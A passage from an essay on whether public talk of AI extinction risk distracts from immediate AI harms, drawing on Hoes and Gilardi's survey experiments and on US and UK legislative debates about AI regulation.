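*Nature*'s complaint depends partly on the claim that talk of extinction makes people care less about harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. In the first experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter. In the third, they gave all of these ratings.

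Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. It didn't consistently lower their concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment it raised their ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, all four groups rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than of causing a catastrophe.

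One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that the evidence doesn't support a systematic effect.

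But the experiments tested members of the public, not legislators. A survey respondent can rate every harm as serious, whereas a committee that spends a day on extinction can't spend that day on facial recognition. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not the effect of years of campaigning on budgets or the choice of expert advisers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes a similar point. Hoes also qualified her claim, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

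Another version of the complaint is that talk of extinction creates hype, which brings investment and distracts from real harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and probably for much of the worry. The paper concedes that technology executives could distract from current harms by resisting regulation while recommending self-regulation. But companies don't need the extinction warning to get what they want, since Trump signed a voluntary accord with six of them while rejecting the warning.

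The legislative record gives little support to the claim that talk of extinction has crowded out other harms. Congress has passed a law against nonconsensual sexual images, including those made with AI, but none on superintelligence. When Baroness Berger asked about superintelligence in the Lords on 3 February, most of the other peers who spoke asked about subjects such as jobs and government contracts. Legislators might still have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. A better test would count parliamentary questions on bias, jobs and privacy before and after extinction became a common subject, and compare legislatures where campaigners were active with those where they weren't.

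### Where the pessimists are right

Some of the pessimism is accurate. Branch said that the only protections in the United States were voluntary, which was true at the federal level, although several states do impose duties on developers. Congress had still passed no comprehensive law by December. The Senate committee that had no AI hearings planned for four months had made a bill on college sports its top priority, as Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise complained. The election campaign took up part of that time, but the committee chose what to do with the rest. Trump has also said plainly that he isn't concerned about extinction.

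In Britain, the peers' debate impressed the blogger lovkush, but he or she thought the minister's closing reply paid only "lip service" to reducing the risks. Lord Tarassenko told the House that the AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary agreements with the companies. The safeguards Burnham announced ten months later still relied on companies agreeing to them.

How bad this is depends on how much time is left. Many important laws take a decade or more, and by that standard three years of debate is a promising start. But in October 2023 Tegmark was convinced that superintelligence could arrive within three years. It didn't, but anyone who thinks it might arrive in the next three has good reason to care more about whether politicians will pass a law in time than about how many of them are listening.
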